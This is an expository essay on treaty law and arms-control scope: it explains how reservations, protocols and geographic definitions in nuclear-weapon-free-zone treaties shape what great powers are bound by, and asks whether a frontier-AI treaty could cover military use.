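# Can AI treaties bind the military use of great powers? Scope limits and exclusions in arms control

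## What it means for a treaty to bind a state

In arms control, states agree with one another to limit the weapons they build, keep, move or use. Most of these agreements are treaties, which bind only the states that join them and apply only to what their text covers. The forces of the most powerful states often fall outside these limits, and negotiators often intended this. The great powers here are the five nuclear-weapon states under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom and France. A treaty on advanced artificial intelligence would face the same difficulty, chiefly with the United States and China, because armed forces also want the technology. Law and the record of older treaties both bear on whether such a treaty could exclude some military uses and still achieve its purpose.

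### Joining, leaving and staying out

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, sets out the rules for making, applying and ending treaties. According to LegaCarta's reference entry, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the Convention restates customary law, the rules that states already follow because they regard them as law. Much of it therefore applies even to states that never joined.

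Joining a treaty normally takes two steps. A representative signs, and later the state ratifies, which means that it deposits a formal document declaring its consent. A vote in the national parliament may have to come first, but the vote alone has no international effect. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook*, a guide for governments, an ordinary signature creates no positive duty to carry out the treaty. It does create a smaller duty. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, the signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. Ratification generally has no deadline, so a state can stay in this halfway position for decades. Kane and Opatowski (2025), in *The Role of Extraregional States in the Middle East WMD-Free Zone*, list the United States as having signed the protocols to the South Pacific's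 nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty in 1996 without ratifying them. (A state that missed the signing can usually accede, which has the same effect as ratification in a single step. In two-party treaties a signature is sometimes enough.)

A state's consent to a treaty binds it only once the treaty enters into force. This happens when the treaty's own conditions are met, such as the arrival of a set date or a certain number of ratifications. If the treaty sets no conditions, it enters into force only when all the negotiating states have consented, so any one of them can block it. The parties must then perform the treaty in good faith and cannot use their domestic law to excuse a failure to do so.

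If a treaty has a withdrawal clause, a party that wants to leave must follow it. If there is no such clause, a party cannot leave without the others' consent unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. In either case, the party must give twelve months' notice. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also permits withdrawal after an unforeseen change of circumstances, but only if the old circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent and the change radically transforms the duties still to be performed. Withdrawal ends a party's future duties under the treaty but does not undo what the parties have already done under it.

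The most important rule for great powers is Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, under which a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a state that never joins (a "third state") without its consent. Under Article 35, a third state acquires a duty only if the parties intended this and the state expressly accepts it in writing. Under Article 36, it can acquire a right by saying nothing, because the law presumes its assent. A treaty rule can also bind third states by becoming customary law, as Article 38 recognizes. Amendments require consent too, so a party that does not accept one stays bound by the old text.

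### Three senses of "bind"

Saying that a treaty binds a state can mean any of three things. The state may have a legal duty, others may be able to verify what it does, or it may act differently because of the treaty.

A state can have a legal duty under a treaty, be open to verification, or change its conduct because of the treaty, without the other two. Suppose a treaty bars its parties from stationing armed drones heavier than 100 kilograms on the islands of a certain archipelago for twenty years from 2030. Corvia ratifies it and so has the duty, but admits no inspectors and keeps its heavy drones in a shed on one of the islands. Belmar does not join and keeps all its drones at its island base, but invites inspectors to count them to reassure its neighbours. Dastan also stays out and admits no inspectors, but it takes its drones home because the island government that used to sell it fuel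 has joined the treaty and now refuses to.

The senses support one another in practice. If one party commits a material breach, Article 60 allows the others to suspend the treaty, in some cases individually, but that remedy is of little use to a party that cannot detect the breach. The third sense is the hardest to establish, because a state that never planned to put drones on the islands would comply perfectly without the treaty having changed its behavior.

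### Scope

Scope means the states, places, objects, activities and period to which a treaty's obligations apply. The drone treaty prohibits its parties from stationing armed drones above 100 kilograms in the archipelago for twenty years from 2030. It covers only stationing, so parties may still build such drones, sell them or fly them over the islands.

The Vienna Convention sets a default for three of these dimensions. Only parties have duties. A treaty applies to the whole territory of each party, though this does not settle how far it applies to a party's forces abroad. And a treaty does not cover acts completed before it entered into force for the state in question. A ban on making something would not cover an example finished the day before entry into force, unless the text also banned keeping or using it.

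No default rule determines which objects and activities a treaty covers, so the drafters have to name them. Where the text leaves coverage unclear, Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties directs readers to the ordinary meaning of its terms, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Silence about military use does not by itself exempt it, so drafters who want an exemption are safer writing it into the text.

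### Five ways to remain outside a rule

Suppose another article of the drone treaty exempts drones aboard visiting warships. This exemption is a carve-out, meaning that the treaty's own text excludes something the rule would otherwise cover. Every party agreed to it and is formally entitled to use it, but in practice it benefits the states whose navies visit distant islands.

A reservation is a statement by which a single state, on joining a treaty, seeks to exclude or modify the legal effect of a provision for itself. Suppose Elland ratifies and attaches a statement that the ban will not apply to its naval base on the largest island. Elland may not make this reservation if the treaty forbids it, if the treaty permits only certain other reservations, or if the exemption is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, another state counts as having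 accepted the reservation if it does not object within twelve months of notification or by the time it joins, whichever is later. States that accept the exemption may rely on it to the same extent in their relations with Elland.

The rule is stricter for a treaty negotiated by only a few states, where each one's consent depended on all the others applying the whole text. Every party must then accept a reservation. Two-party treaties do not allow for reservations at all. Under the guidelines in the Centre for International Law's *2011 Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* (2011), a "reservation" that a state attaches to a bilateral treaty before it enters into force is a request to the other party to change the terms. A treaty between the United States and China alone would therefore have to carry its exemptions in the agreed text or in a side agreement.

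Farrow, another party, declares on ratifying that it understands "station" to mean keeping a drone on an island for more than thirty days. This looks like an interpretive declaration, a statement of how a state reads a provision, which does not formally change its obligation. Such declarations are hard to distinguish from reservations, and treaty law was ambiguous on the distinction when the International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that drafted the Vienna Convention, took up the subject of reservations. The Commission's final guidelines classify a statement by the legal effect the state intends, whatever the state calls it. If the treaty defines stationing as any overnight stay, Farrow has made a reservation. The rules on reservations also apply if Farrow makes its consent conditional on the thirty-day reading.

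Much then depends on who decides whether a statement counts as a reservation. Where a treaty prohibits reservations, the UN Secretary-General, the official record-keeper for more than 550 treaties, refuses a ratification that comes with an obvious one. In doubtful cases, according to the *Treaty Handbook*, he may ask the state what it meant, and he accepts the ratification if the state formally replies that the statement is only a declaration. Great powers have used this leeway. Kane and Opatowski note that nuclear-weapon states attached statements to a Latin American protocol that forbids reservations, and that these may amount to reservations in practice.

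Unlike an exemption, the 100-kilogram threshold helps define what the ban covers, so a 99-kilogram drone was never banned. The threshold looks neutral because it doesn't single out any state. Engineers can also design drones to weigh just under it.

Finally, Belmar and Dastan used the simplest method and did not join. A state that stays out does not have to draft or justify anything, and other states cannot object as they can to a reservation. But a non-member also has no vote on amendments to the rule.

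Under Article 17 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can consent to be bound by part of a treaty only if the treaty or the other contracting states permit it. The 1980 convention on certain conventional weapons, for example, requires a joining state to accept at least two of its protocols and lets it decline the rest. Other treaties contain optional clauses, which a state can accept in addition to its basic duties. The International Law Commission's commentary explains that such clauses start from the opposite presumption to reservations, since a state has no duties under them until it accepts them. Drafters could put military activities in an optional chapter, and a great power could then join the treaty without accepting that chapter. Dropping a duty after joining is harder still, because a party that withdraws must ordinarily withdraw from the whole treaty.

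### Frontier AI as the thing to be limited

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the category changes as models improve. Developers train a model by having computers process very large amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs get better. The size of a training run is usually given in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations, and a treaty could set a threshold in FLOP as the drone treaty does in kilograms. Deployment means putting the finished model to use. For a treaty's scope, training and deployment are activities, while the model and the computers are objects. The largest training runs need big, expensive computing facilities, but the owner of a finished model can copy its files and run them elsewhere. The same model can answer customers' questions for a bank and sort intelligence reports for a defence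 ministry.

### The sceptical argument

A sceptic about AI treaties can build a case out of these materials. Reconstructed in its tightest form, it runs as follows.

1. A treaty obliges only the states that consent to it.
2. Great powers consent only where a treaty leaves out the military options they value.
3. Nobody can separate military frontier AI from civilian frontier AI.
4. So an AI treaty will either omit great-power military use or lack the great powers.

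The first premise is that a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. A sceptic would add that customary law offers little help, because a rule is unlikely to become general law if the few states that build the most capable systems act against it.

The second premise is a generalisation about history, so it would be damaged by one good example of a great power accepting a real limit on a weapon or deployment it wanted to keep. Whether a case counts depends on what "value" means. If an option counts as unvalued simply because a state gave it up, no event could refute the premise. A fair test needs independent evidence that the state valued the option, such as money spent, forces already in place or resistance during the negotiations.

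The first two premises already yield the dilemma in the conclusion. The third, a technical one, rules out the obvious way of living with it, which is to regulate civilian AI and leave the armed forces alone. If the same training run serves both civilian and military purposes, exempting military work exempts any developer with a defence customer, which defeats the rule. A treaty that covered all training would include the military's models, and by the second premise the great powers would then stay out. To reject this step, a critic has to find something that does separate civilian from military AI, perhaps a type of facility, a size of training run or a particular use.

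The conclusion concerns legal duty, the first sense of "bind". The sceptic's stronger claim, that an AI treaty would not change great-power conduct, also requires that states do not change their behaviour in response to rules they have not accepted. In the invented case, Dastan did change its behaviour in response to such rules.

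## How outside powers join a regional ban, and on what conditions

A nuclear-weapon-free zone is a region whose states ban nuclear weapons from their territory by treaty. Five such treaties cover inhabited regions: Tlatelolco (Latin America and the Caribbean, 1967), Rarotonga (the South Pacific, 1985), Bangkok (Southeast Asia, 1995), Pelindaba (Africa, 1996) and the Central Asian treaty (2006). By 2014 they included 115 states, or 60 per cent of UN members, according to *Nuclear Weapon Free Zones and Banning Nuclear Weapons*, a briefing paper by the campaign group Article 36.

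The states in a nuclear-weapon-free zone have all renounced nuclear weapons. They worry about the weapons of outside powers, which are states outside the region that have forces, bases or territory in it. Only states of the region can join the zone treaties, so the treaties place no duties on outside powers.

The members of a regional ban can outlaw an outside power's nuclear weapons on their own territory without its help. Article 1 of the Treaty of Tlatelolco, printed in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), requires each party to prevent anyone from storing or deploying nuclear weapons in its territory. But the members' promises cannot stop an outside power from firing a missile at them, testing a bomb in the ocean nearby or storing warheads on an island it governs.

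Protocols are meant to close this gap. In the zone treaties, a protocol is a separate agreement, attached to the main treaty, that outside powers sign and ratify like any other treaty. The regional states write it, usually after consulting the nuclear-weapon states, as the UN Disarmament Commission's 1999 guidelines recommend. Consultation also gives outside powers some influence over the main treaty. Kane and Opatowski report that the Central Asian negotiators considered a clause letting neighbouring states join later but left it out, partly because the United States objected to an open-ended zone.

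Tlatelolco's drafters also tried to put pressure on the outside powers. By default, the treaty enters into force for a state only after every nuclear power, and every outside state with territory in the zone, has ratified the relevant protocol. A state may waive these requirements for itself, and most states did so when they ratified. Brazil ratified in 1968 but did not waive them until 1994, so the clause seems to have served mainly to postpone Brazil's own duties.

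### The promises

Outside powers are asked for up to four promises. The best known is the negative security assurance, a promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against a given state. All five treaties have a protocol containing one, but the coverage varies. The Tlatelolco protocol covers only states for which the treaty is in force. The South Pacific and African protocols also cover territories in the zone that an outside power governs, if that power has accepted the ban there. The Bangkok protocol would forbid any use of nuclear weapons within the zone, regardless of the target.

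The treaties of Rarotonga and Pelindaba each have a separate protocol against nuclear testing. Rarotonga's protocol covers the whole South Pacific zone, including the high seas within it.

The third promise is to respect the zone's status, which in most protocols means not contributing to a violation of the treaty. If a nuclear-weapon state persuaded a member to store its warheads, the nuclear-weapon state would break this promise and the member would break the treaty.

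Finally, states that govern territory inside a zone promise to apply the ban there. Of the four promises, only this one also concerns non-nuclear outside states. The Netherlands accepted it for its Caribbean territories in 1971, while Spain, which holds two cities on the Moroccan coast, has not signed the African equivalent. Kane and Opatowski list France as having ratified the African protocol in 1996, but the United Nations' *Protocols to the Nuclear-Weapon-Free-Zone Treaties* lists it as having neither signed nor ratified. The first account is more likely to be right, since France attached a declaration to the protocol in April 1996.

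Outside powers' commitments are subject to little verification. The territorial protocols require international inspections of civilian nuclear material in the territories concerned. The no-use promise has no inspectors, and it is hard to see what they could inspect. Under Tlatelolco, the regional agency that supervises the treaty makes decisions that affect only the treaty's parties, so the nuclear-weapon states take on duties without coming under the agency's authority.

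### Who has joined

The table gives the year in which each nuclear-weapon state ratified the protocol containing the no-use promise, with the year of signature in brackets.

| Zone treaty | China | France | Russia | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tlatelolco | 1974 (1973) | 1974 (1973) | 1979 (1978) | 1969 (1967) | 1971 (1968) |
| Rarotonga | 1988 (1987) | 1996 (1996) | 1988 (1986) | 1997 (1996) | Not ratified (1996) |
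| Bangkok | Not signed | Not signed | Not signed | Not signed | Not signed |
| Pelindaba | 1997 (1996) | 1996 (1996) | 2011 (1996) | 2001 (1996) | Not ratified (1996) |
| Central Asia | 2015 (2014) | 2014 (2014) | 2015 (2014) | 2015 (2014) | Not ratified (2014) |

These years come from the United Nations summary, which is current as of December 2020. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reports no change for the first three treaties by 12 March 2026, and Kane and Opatowski report none for the other two in 2025.

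Tlatelolco is the only zone for which all five nuclear-weapon states have ratified a protocol. The United States has not yet ratified the protocols it signed for other zones. The President sent the South Pacific and African protocols to the Senate on 2 May 2011, fifteen years after the United States had signed them, and the Central Asian one on 27 April 2015. Ratification needs the consent of two thirds of the senators voting. For Tlatelolco, the United States took about three years from signature to ratification.

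Until it ratifies, the United States has only a signatory's duty not to defeat the protocols' object and purpose. It has made no binding promise not to use nuclear weapons against the members of these three zones, or to keep nuclear weapons out of American Samoa and Jarvis Island, which lie inside the South Pacific zone. Its policy, however, is not to use them against any non-nuclear state that belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and complies with its non-proliferation obligations. This assurance comes from the 2022 review of US nuclear policy, and the US representative restated it in 2024 at the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva.

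The nuclear-weapon states object to the Bangkok protocol's reach over the sea and to its ban on using nuclear weapons within the zone or firing them from there at targets outside. According to the United Nations, the United States has also asked whether protocol parties would have a right to be heard in the treaty's executive bodies. Negotiators have reportedly agreed on a revised text that limits the no-use promise to the treaty's members. The statements that the nuclear-weapon states want to attach are now delaying signature. After talks resumed in 2011, France, Russia and the United Kingdom said they would submit reservations, which some Southeast Asian governments will not accept.

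### Conditions on the no-use promise

Similar statements accompany most of the promises in the table. The most common condition concerns an attack in alliance with a nuclear-weapon state. When Britain ratified the South Pacific protocol, it declared that its no-use promise would not apply if a zone member attacked it "in association or alliance with a nuclear-weapon State". The exception also covers attacks on British territories, forces and allies, and on any state to which Britain has a security commitment. Russia's declaration on the African zone is even wider, because it covers both aggression that a member commits jointly with a nuclear state and aggression by a member that merely has alliance obligations to one.

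A second condition is that zone members do not breach their treaty obligations. China said in 1988 that it might reconsider its South Pacific promises if a zone member or another nuclear-weapon state took "any action in gross violation of the Treaty and its attached Protocols" that changed the zone's status and endangered Chinese security. Britain does not consider itself bound by its promises if a zone member is in material breach of its obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

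France sets a simpler condition that none of its promises may impair "the full exercise of the inherent right of self-defence", which Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises. This condition applies whether or not the attacker has a nuclear ally.

Some conditions concern threats or changes that the protocols do not cover. Britain reserved the right to withdraw from its African and Central Asian promises if the development or spread of other weapons of mass destruction, such as chemical and biological ones, made this necessary. Russia has said that its promises lapse if a member allows nuclear weapons to be stored on its territory or pass through it. Storage would breach the zone treaties anyway, but transit often would not, because most of them let each member decide whether to admit foreign ships and aircraft. A member could therefore lose Russia's promise by allowing transit that its treaty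 permits.

Several nuclear-weapon states also declared that amendments to Tlatelolco would not bind them without their express consent. These declarations change little for the members, since treaty law already protects a state from new duties. Later protocols contain a similar rule. Under the Central Asian one, which the Centre for International Law reproduces in *2014 Protocol to the Treaty on a Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone in Central Asia* (2019), each outside power must tell the depositary, the treaty's official record-keeper, in writing whether it accepts any change that an amendment makes to its duties. The South Pacific no-use protocol also covers enlargement of the zone, which became a practical question when the Marshall Islands joined Rarotonga in March 2025. Each outside power may accept any resulting change in its duties by written notice. It is unclear from the text whether the promise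 to "Parties to the Treaty" covers the new member before an outside power gives that notice.

A statement made at ratification can also widen a state's commitment. When the United States ratified the Latin American protocol in 1971, it volunteered to treat outside states' territories in the region like those of members, if the outside states had accepted the ban there. The United States acknowledged that the protocol did not require this in its declaration, printed in the UN General Assembly's *Status of the Implementation of General Assembly Resolution 2666 (XXV)* (1971).

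### A zone member joins an attack

Suppose Halvia, an invented party to the Treaty of Rarotonga, has a nuclear-armed ally. The ally attacks another nuclear-weapon state's fleet with conventional weapons, and Halvia sends two frigates to help its ally. Is the attacked state still bound by its promise not to use nuclear weapons against Halvia?

Without any attached statements, the protocol would probably still bind the state under attack. Rarotonga bans nuclear explosives but does not ban conventional war, so Halvia has not breached it, and the state under attack cannot suspend the treaty for material breach. (How far war itself suspends treaties is unsettled and is not considered here.) That state could withdraw from the protocol by declaring that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, but it would have to give three months' notice, or twelve under the African protocol.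 A naval war could be over by then, which is one reason why nuclear-weapon states want conditions that take effect at once.

Under the statements, the answer depends on whose fleet Halvia attacked. If the fleet is British, the promise lapses, because Halvia attacked it in alliance with a nuclear-weapon state. If it is French, France may invoke self-defence, but it would still have to show that a nuclear response was necessary and proportionate.

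The Soviet declaration of 1988, which Russia inherited, is harder to apply. It refers to actions that violate a member's main non-nuclear commitments "and" to aggression with a nuclear state's support, without making clear whether both are required. Halvia stays covered by the promise only if they are. Under Russia's clearer declaration on the African protocol, a member of that zone in the same position would lose the promise.

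China's declaration makes an exception only for a gross violation of the treaty or its protocols. Sending frigates is not one, so on the text Halvia would keep its protection against Chinese nuclear weapons even while fighting China. It would lose that protection if it had also let its ally station nuclear weapons on its soil. China has told a UN conference that it is the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states to promise unconditionally not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states. Its South Pacific declaration is not quite unconditional, but its exception is the narrowest of the four.

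The United States has no ratified promise to Halvia that could lapse. In Latin America, where it has one, it declared that an armed attack by a member "assisted by a nuclear-weapon State" would be incompatible with the member's duties under the treaty. *Letter From the Under Secretary of State (Richardson)*, an internal letter sent to the Defense Department in 1970, explains that the United States gave its promise in return for the members' promises. If a member committed a material breach, the United States could treat its promise not to use nuclear weapons as no longer binding.

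This argument depends on a broad reading of Tlatelolco. The treaty forbids members to participate "in any way" in the use, possession or control of nuclear weapons, and it is not obvious that a member does so by fighting with conventional weapons beside a nuclear-armed ally. But the protocol forbids reservations, and this argument let the United States present its statement as an understanding of what the members had already promised.

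These declarations leave the powers' other promises mostly in force. Britain's declaration on an allied attack releases it only from the no-use article, so it is still barred from testing nuclear weapons in the South Pacific or stationing them in its own territory there. France attached its self-defence statement to all three South Pacific protocols, so it could try to argue that an attack justified stationing weapons in its Pacific territories, but a nuclear test would be hard to justify as self-defence.

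### Do the conditions empty the promise?

Article 36 calls the reservations problematic because the nuclear-weapon states keep a right to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances. Vague drafting strengthens the objection. Kane and Opatowski point out that an attack "supported by" a nuclear-weapon state could mean one in which that state's forces fight, or one that it only helps to finance. The state considering a nuclear strike would itself decide whether the condition was met, probably under time pressure.

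Even with all its conditions, Britain has given up quite a lot. It may not use nuclear weapons against a complying member that is at peace with it, or even against one that attacks it without the backing of a nuclear-armed state. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, twelve years before it ratified Tlatelolco. If it invaded again today, alone and in compliance with its nuclear obligations, the British promise would remain in force. The promise would also still protect a complying member that stayed out of the war when its ally attacked Britain.

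The French promise is much closer to being empty. The UN Charter already prohibits states from using force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, so a promise that does not apply when France acts in self-defence forbids little that the Charter allows. France's specific, public commitment to named states may still matter, but more politically than legally.

A state can also give up little by making a promise because it never wanted the option. The 1970 letter gives two reasons why Washington found the Latin American promise acceptable. The United States had a special historic relationship with its neighbours, and it was difficult to imagine circumstances in which it would want to use nuclear weapons against a complying member. A fair test of the sceptic's second premise requires independent evidence of this kind, and here the evidence favours the sceptic. In return,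 Richardson expected the members to prevent any repeat of the Soviet deployment in Cuba.

Even so, the promise has proved harder to limit to particular states than a policy would have been. Cuba had not joined Tlatelolco in 1970, and the letter named it as a state the promise did not cover. But the promise extends to any state for which the treaty is in force. When Cuba ratified in 2002, the United States therefore became legally bound not to use nuclear weapons against Cuba, subject to the US conditions, without taking any new decision.

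A government can also change a policy faster than it can leave a ratified protocol. A US president can replace the assurance in the 2022 review by issuing a new document, without any other state's agreement. To leave a protocol, a government must give three or twelve months' notice, depending on the zone, and cite a threat to its supreme interests or, under Tlatelolco, to the peace and security of a party. Britain says it words its declarations to match its national policy on assurances, so the protocol may add nothing of substance at ratification. It becomes useful if the policy later loosens, because the legal promise still applies.

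A more serious problem is that these promises might not hold in a crisis. Middle Eastern governments discussing a zone of their own have pointed to the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom gave Ukraine security assurances in exchange for the nuclear weapons on its soil. Russia invaded in 2014 and argued that the assurances concerned only nuclear weapons, which it had not used. The comparison is imperfect, because US officials had chosen the word "assurances" to avoid suggesting a legal commitment, while the zone protocols are legally binding. But neither their legal status nor the removal of every condition would stop a nuclear-weapon state that had decided to break one.

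The Southeast Asian states have so far declined to accept the conditions. More than thirty years after they signed the Bangkok treaty, none of the five nuclear powers has given them a promise covering the zone, even a conditional one. Holding out makes sense if they expect better terms, or if they think that accepting the conditions would legitimise nuclear use in the cases described. Otherwise, a promise on British terms would give them more protection than they have now, though one on French terms would add little.

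## Where a ban applies: territory, sea zones and foreign bases

The nuclear-weapon states have not signed the protocol to Southeast Asia's Bangkok Treaty, partly because the treaty covers more sea than they will accept. Every zone treaty has to define where it applies, and drafters do this with two terms that are easy to confuse.

"Territory" means the area over which a state is sovereign. The Treaty of Pelindaba defines it as land, internal waters, territorial sea and archipelagic waters (the sea between the islands of a state such as Indonesia), together with the airspace above and the seabed beneath. Kane and Opatowski find similar definitions in most of the other zone treaties. The "zone of application" is the area in which a treaty's obligations apply. It may cover only the members' combined territories or extend into open ocean.

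Drafters have defined these zones in three ways. The Bangkok and Central Asian treaties list the states in the zone. The Treaty of Pelindaba uses a map in an annex. The Treaty of Tlatelolco gives coordinates that enclose a large part of the western hemisphere, and the Treaty of Rarotonga uses both coordinates and a map.

The choice matters most where ownership is disputed. A treaty that uses a list of names can avoid taking a position on a border dispute. The Central Asian treaty has a clause preserving each member's rights in disputes over land or waters, which is useful around the Caspian Sea, where the coastal states have not agreed on their boundaries. Avoiding a position is harder with a map, which must either show or omit an island that two states claim. Coordinates apply regardless of ownership, so they also cover sea that belongs to nobody.

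### Open sea inside the zone

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea divides the ocean by distance from the coast. A coastal state is sovereign over a territorial sea of up to 12 nautical miles (about 22 kilometres). Beyond that, out to 200 nautical miles, it may have an exclusive economic zone, where it controls fishing, drilling and other uses of natural resources while foreign ships and aircraft keep their freedom to pass. Its continental shelf covers only the seabed and in some places extends to 350 nautical miles. The high seas begin where the economic zones end, and no state has jurisdiction over them. The United States is the only nuclear-weapon state that has not joined the convention, though it claims the same freedoms of navigation.

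The South Pacific zone includes large areas of high seas, but its members have few duties there. By default, the Treaty of Rarotonga and its protocols apply only to territory within the zone. A member must therefore prevent other states from stationing nuclear weapons on its islands, but need not act against a foreign submarine carrying them 100 nautical miles offshore. Only the protocol on testing extends to the high seas.

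The African treaty has the same default, but some of its duties apply wherever a member acts. Members may not develop, make or possess nuclear explosives "by any means anywhere", so the drafters did not need to set a geographic boundary for this ban.

The members have no authority over the high seas, so they cannot ban foreign nuclear weapons there. Such limits apply to outside powers only if those powers consent through a protocol.

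Tlatelolco is harder to interpret. Kane and Opatowski summarise its no-use promise inconsistently, describing it in one table as protecting the treaty's members and in another as forbidding nuclear use anywhere inside the treaty's coordinates. The protocol's wording supports the first version, because the nuclear-weapon states promise not to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's Contracting Parties, without specifying a place. A nuclear power that dropped a nuclear depth charge on another nuclear power's submarine in the Atlantic, inside the coordinates, would not break this promise, though a nuclear strike on a Mexican frigate in the same waters presumably would. France and Russia guarded against a wider reading by stating that they consider the treaty limited to the members' territorial sea and airspace.

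The table compares the rules for a nuclear-armed submarine 100 nautical miles off a member's coast, assuming the submarine's government has ratified every protocol without conditions.

| Treaty | How the drafters drew the zone | Is the submarine inside it? | What its government may not do from there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tlatelolco | Coordinates | Yes | Use nuclear weapons against a member |
| Rarotonga | Coordinates and a map | Yes | Use nuclear weapons against a member, or test one |
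| Bangkok (original protocol) | Named states | Yes | Use nuclear weapons against anyone |
| Pelindaba | Map | No | Use nuclear weapons against a member |

### Southeast Asia's larger zone

The Bangkok treaty is unusual in covering its members' exclusive economic zones and continental shelves, but not the high seas. The region's geography led the drafters to include these areas. Indonesia and the Philippines are the world's two largest archipelagic states, and the zone contains some of the busiest shipping routes, including the Strait of Malacca.

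The added sea area changed little for the members. Some of their duties apply "anywhere inside or outside the Zone", and others concern what they let foreign states do "in its territory", so these duties don't depend on where the economic zone ends. The addition mattered much more to the nuclear-weapon states, because their no-use promise would cover the whole treaty zone. Under that promise, an American submarine in Indonesia's economic zone could not lawfully fire a nuclear missile at a Chinese warship nearby, or at a target thousands of kilometres outside the region.

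The nuclear-weapon states also feared that coastal governments would use the treaty to turn away ships that might carry nuclear weapons. Some experts think this fear is exaggerated, since the treaty preserves rights under the law of the sea. But it is not obvious from the text which bans extend to the economic zones, and a navy has little reason to accept a limit if it cannot tell where the limit applies.

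Under the reported compromise, the nuclear-weapon states would have to observe only the ban on dumping radioactive waste in the economic zones and on the continental shelves, according to Kane and Opatowski. The United States told the Conference on Disarmament in January 2012 that the two sides had resolved their long-standing differences over the protocol's language. The protocol has still not opened for signature because of the dispute over attached statements. The members also have not decided whether the five powers may sign one at a time or only as a group, which would allow one reluctant power to hold up the others.

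This affects China and Russia, which were reportedly ready to sign in 2025, but neither had signed by 12 March 2026, the date of the James Martin Center's most recent list.

China objected separately that the zone includes places in the South China Sea that both China and treaty members claim. Kane and Opatowski describe a planned memorandum with one nuclear-weapon state, evidently China, under which the treaty would not affect that state's territory, economic zone or continental shelf. This would resolve China's objection without settling which places the treaty covers. A member could consider a disputed reef inside the zone while China considered it outside, and China could argue that the treaty placed no limit on what it stationed there.

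### Islands left out and bases let in

The drafters of the South Pacific treaty avoided such quarrels by drawing the zone so that most of the islands linked to the United States lay outside it, to the north. Palau and the Federated States of Micronesia also stayed out because of their Compacts of Free Association, which give the United States special defence rights. Under Palau's compact, the United States has full responsibility for the country's security and defence.

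Land outside a zone can still have its own limits. Palauans had strong anti-nuclear feelings, and the United States agreed with Palau not to use, test, store or dispose of nuclear weapons there. It kept the right to bring in nuclear-capable ships and aircraft without disclosing what they carried. On storage, membership of the zone would have required roughly the same. But the United States made its promise to one small ally, with which it can renegotiate, and avoided a rule that a whole region would interpret.

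A country left outside the treaty's zone may not stay outside either. The Marshall Islands, which also have a compact with the United States, were outside for decades before joining the treaty in 2025.

The relevant Tlatelolco protocol applies the ban to land in Latin America for which an outside state is responsible "de jure or de facto", meaning in law or in practice. When the United States ratified it in 1981, it accepted the ban on its own territory in Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands, and at its naval base at Guantanamo Bay, which it has leased from Cuba since 1903.

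The words "de facto" matter at Guantanamo because Cuba is sovereign there but has no control. Cuba had wanted the dispute over the base resolved before it joined. When it signed in 1995, it declared that a solution was a precondition for its continued adherence, but it ratified in 2002 without one. Cuba cannot enforce a ban inside the base, so only the American promise has practical effect there. Britain and Argentina have a similar arrangement for the Falkland Islands, which both claim. Each accepted the treaty's duties for the territory it actually controls, without having to concede anything about ownership.

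Guantanamo is therefore a counterexample to the sceptic's second premise, since the United States, a great power, accepted a regional ban at a working military base. But it is a weak one without evidence that the United States wanted to keep nuclear weapons there. The base is close to the American mainland, so storing nuclear weapons there would add little to their reach.

### Diego Garcia on the map

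Diego Garcia is a harder test. It is the largest island of the Indian Ocean's Chagos Archipelago, which Britain detached from Mauritius in 1965, according to the scholarly note *Agreement between the United Kingdom and Mauritius concerning the Chagos Archipelago*. Britain and the United States run a joint base there. American forces have attacked Afghanistan and Yemen from it, as Report's *Mauritius tells UK it will wait until end-July for Chagos deal* (2026) recounts. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, describes the island in *African Nuclear-Weapon-Free-Zone (ANWFZ) Treaty (Pelindaba Treaty)* as a former base for American nuclear weapons, which is some independent evidence that a great power valued the option of keeping them there.

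The African zone includes the continent, the island states of the Organization of African Unity (the forerunner of the African Union) and any other islands that the Organization's resolutions treat as African. A 1980 resolution backed Mauritius's claim to Diego Garcia, and Mauritius insisted on recognition of this claim during the negotiations. The drafters drew a broken line on the treaty's map around the Chagos Archipelago, which includes Diego Garcia, with a note that the archipelago appears "without prejudice to the question of sovereignty". This history comes from a State Department analysis in the U.S. Senate's *Protocols I and II to the African Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone Treaty* (2011).

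The note did not satisfy Britain. When it ratified the protocols against nuclear use and testing in 2001, it declared that it had no doubt about its sovereignty over the islands and did not accept their inclusion without its consent. It added that, by joining the protocols, it did "not accept any legal obligation in respect of that Territory".

A third African protocol asks outside states to apply the ban in territory for which they are responsible "de jure or de facto". These are the words that worked at Guantanamo, but only France and Spain may join the African version. Kane and Opatowski connect Britain's exclusion with African support for Mauritius's claim. An invitation might have looked like recognition of British ownership. Whatever the motive, the drafters put the island on the map without giving the state that controlled it a way to accept the ban there. (Even an invitation does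 not always help. France regards Mayotte, which the Comoros claims, as an integral part of the French Republic and joined on that basis. Spain regards the Canary Islands, Ceuta and Melilla as integral parts of Spain and stayed out.)

The United States reached the same conclusion as Britain for slightly different reasons. Its analysts conceded that Diego Garcia was within the treaty's geographic area, but argued that it was not "territory" of the zone because it was under the sovereign control of Britain, which could join neither the treaty nor the territorial protocol. This argument is somewhat weak, since the treaty's definition of territory doesn't mention who owns the land, and the same analysts counted French and Spanish islands as part of the zone. Article 4 supports their conclusion better, because it bans stationing nuclear weapons in the territory of a party, and Diego Garcia is not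 the territory of any party if Britain is sovereign.

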